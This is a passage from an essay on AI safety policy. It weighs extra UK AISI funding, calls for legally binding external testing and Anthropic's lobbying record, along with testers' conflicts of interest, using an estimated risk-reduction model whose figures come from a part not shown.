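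The British government responded in October 2026 by announcing another £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological security, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute could use the money to test more models and hire more people, but it already finds serious problems in every leading model it tests. More testers would not change its main difficulty, which is that a company can release a model despite those problems.

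Many people think outside testing needs legal force. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, says that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". According to The New York Times, the institute does not receive information about how companies train their best models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be partly true, since the terms probably differ between companies, but any company could end such access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

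Some AI executives also want binding rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and he has proposed a law that would include embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed an open letter in August 2026 asking for tools to slow frontier development deliberately. The CAIS statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, and the center also says the company tried to weaken safety bills. Even if these accusations are true, a company can sincerely want rules for the whole industry while fighting those that would burden it most.

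A law could help with both inputs that reverse the account's result. A tester's finding is more likely to change a decision if a regulator can stop a release, and each company has less to fear from slowing down if the law binds them all. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their safety commitments, development speeds up, and the faster pace gives them a reason to loosen them further. A promise by one company can't break that cycle, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause.

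With the sceptical numbers, even a law that made every decisive change ten times as likely would raise the reduction only from 0.05 points to 0.5. The law would also have to cut the race effect from 2.0 points to 0.5 for the two to be equal. A weak law that only made companies hire auditors probably wouldn't do that. A strong one could still fail if officials ignored the testers, as they largely seem to have done in June, or if it came too late. Illinois, for example, will not require its first audits until 2028. Even so, the argument for legal force is the most convincing of these, because it addresses the main weakness of voluntary testing.

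Some critics of METR imply that the two groups of former OpenAI staff are too entangled to weigh against each other. Gyges comes closest to this view, pointing to METR's social ties and its reliance on Anthropic's goodwill. UK AISI has had similar ties. Its co-founder and chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its current value. UK AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it could publish its findings six days after the announcement because Anthropic had given it access.

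Hogarth's sale shows that people can remove some of these conflicts, though it may cost them money. The dependence on access is harder to remove, but it affects some channels much more than others. ARC's mathematics, Kokotajlo's forecasts and the safety committee at OpenAI do not need Anthropic's permission. A reader who distrusted every result that relied on that permission could remove METR's and the governments' rows. The hopeful total would then fall from 1.08 points to 0.70, still more than the 0.50 points that the race adds in that column. But more than half of that 0.70 would come from ARC, whose methods no frontier company appears to use yet.
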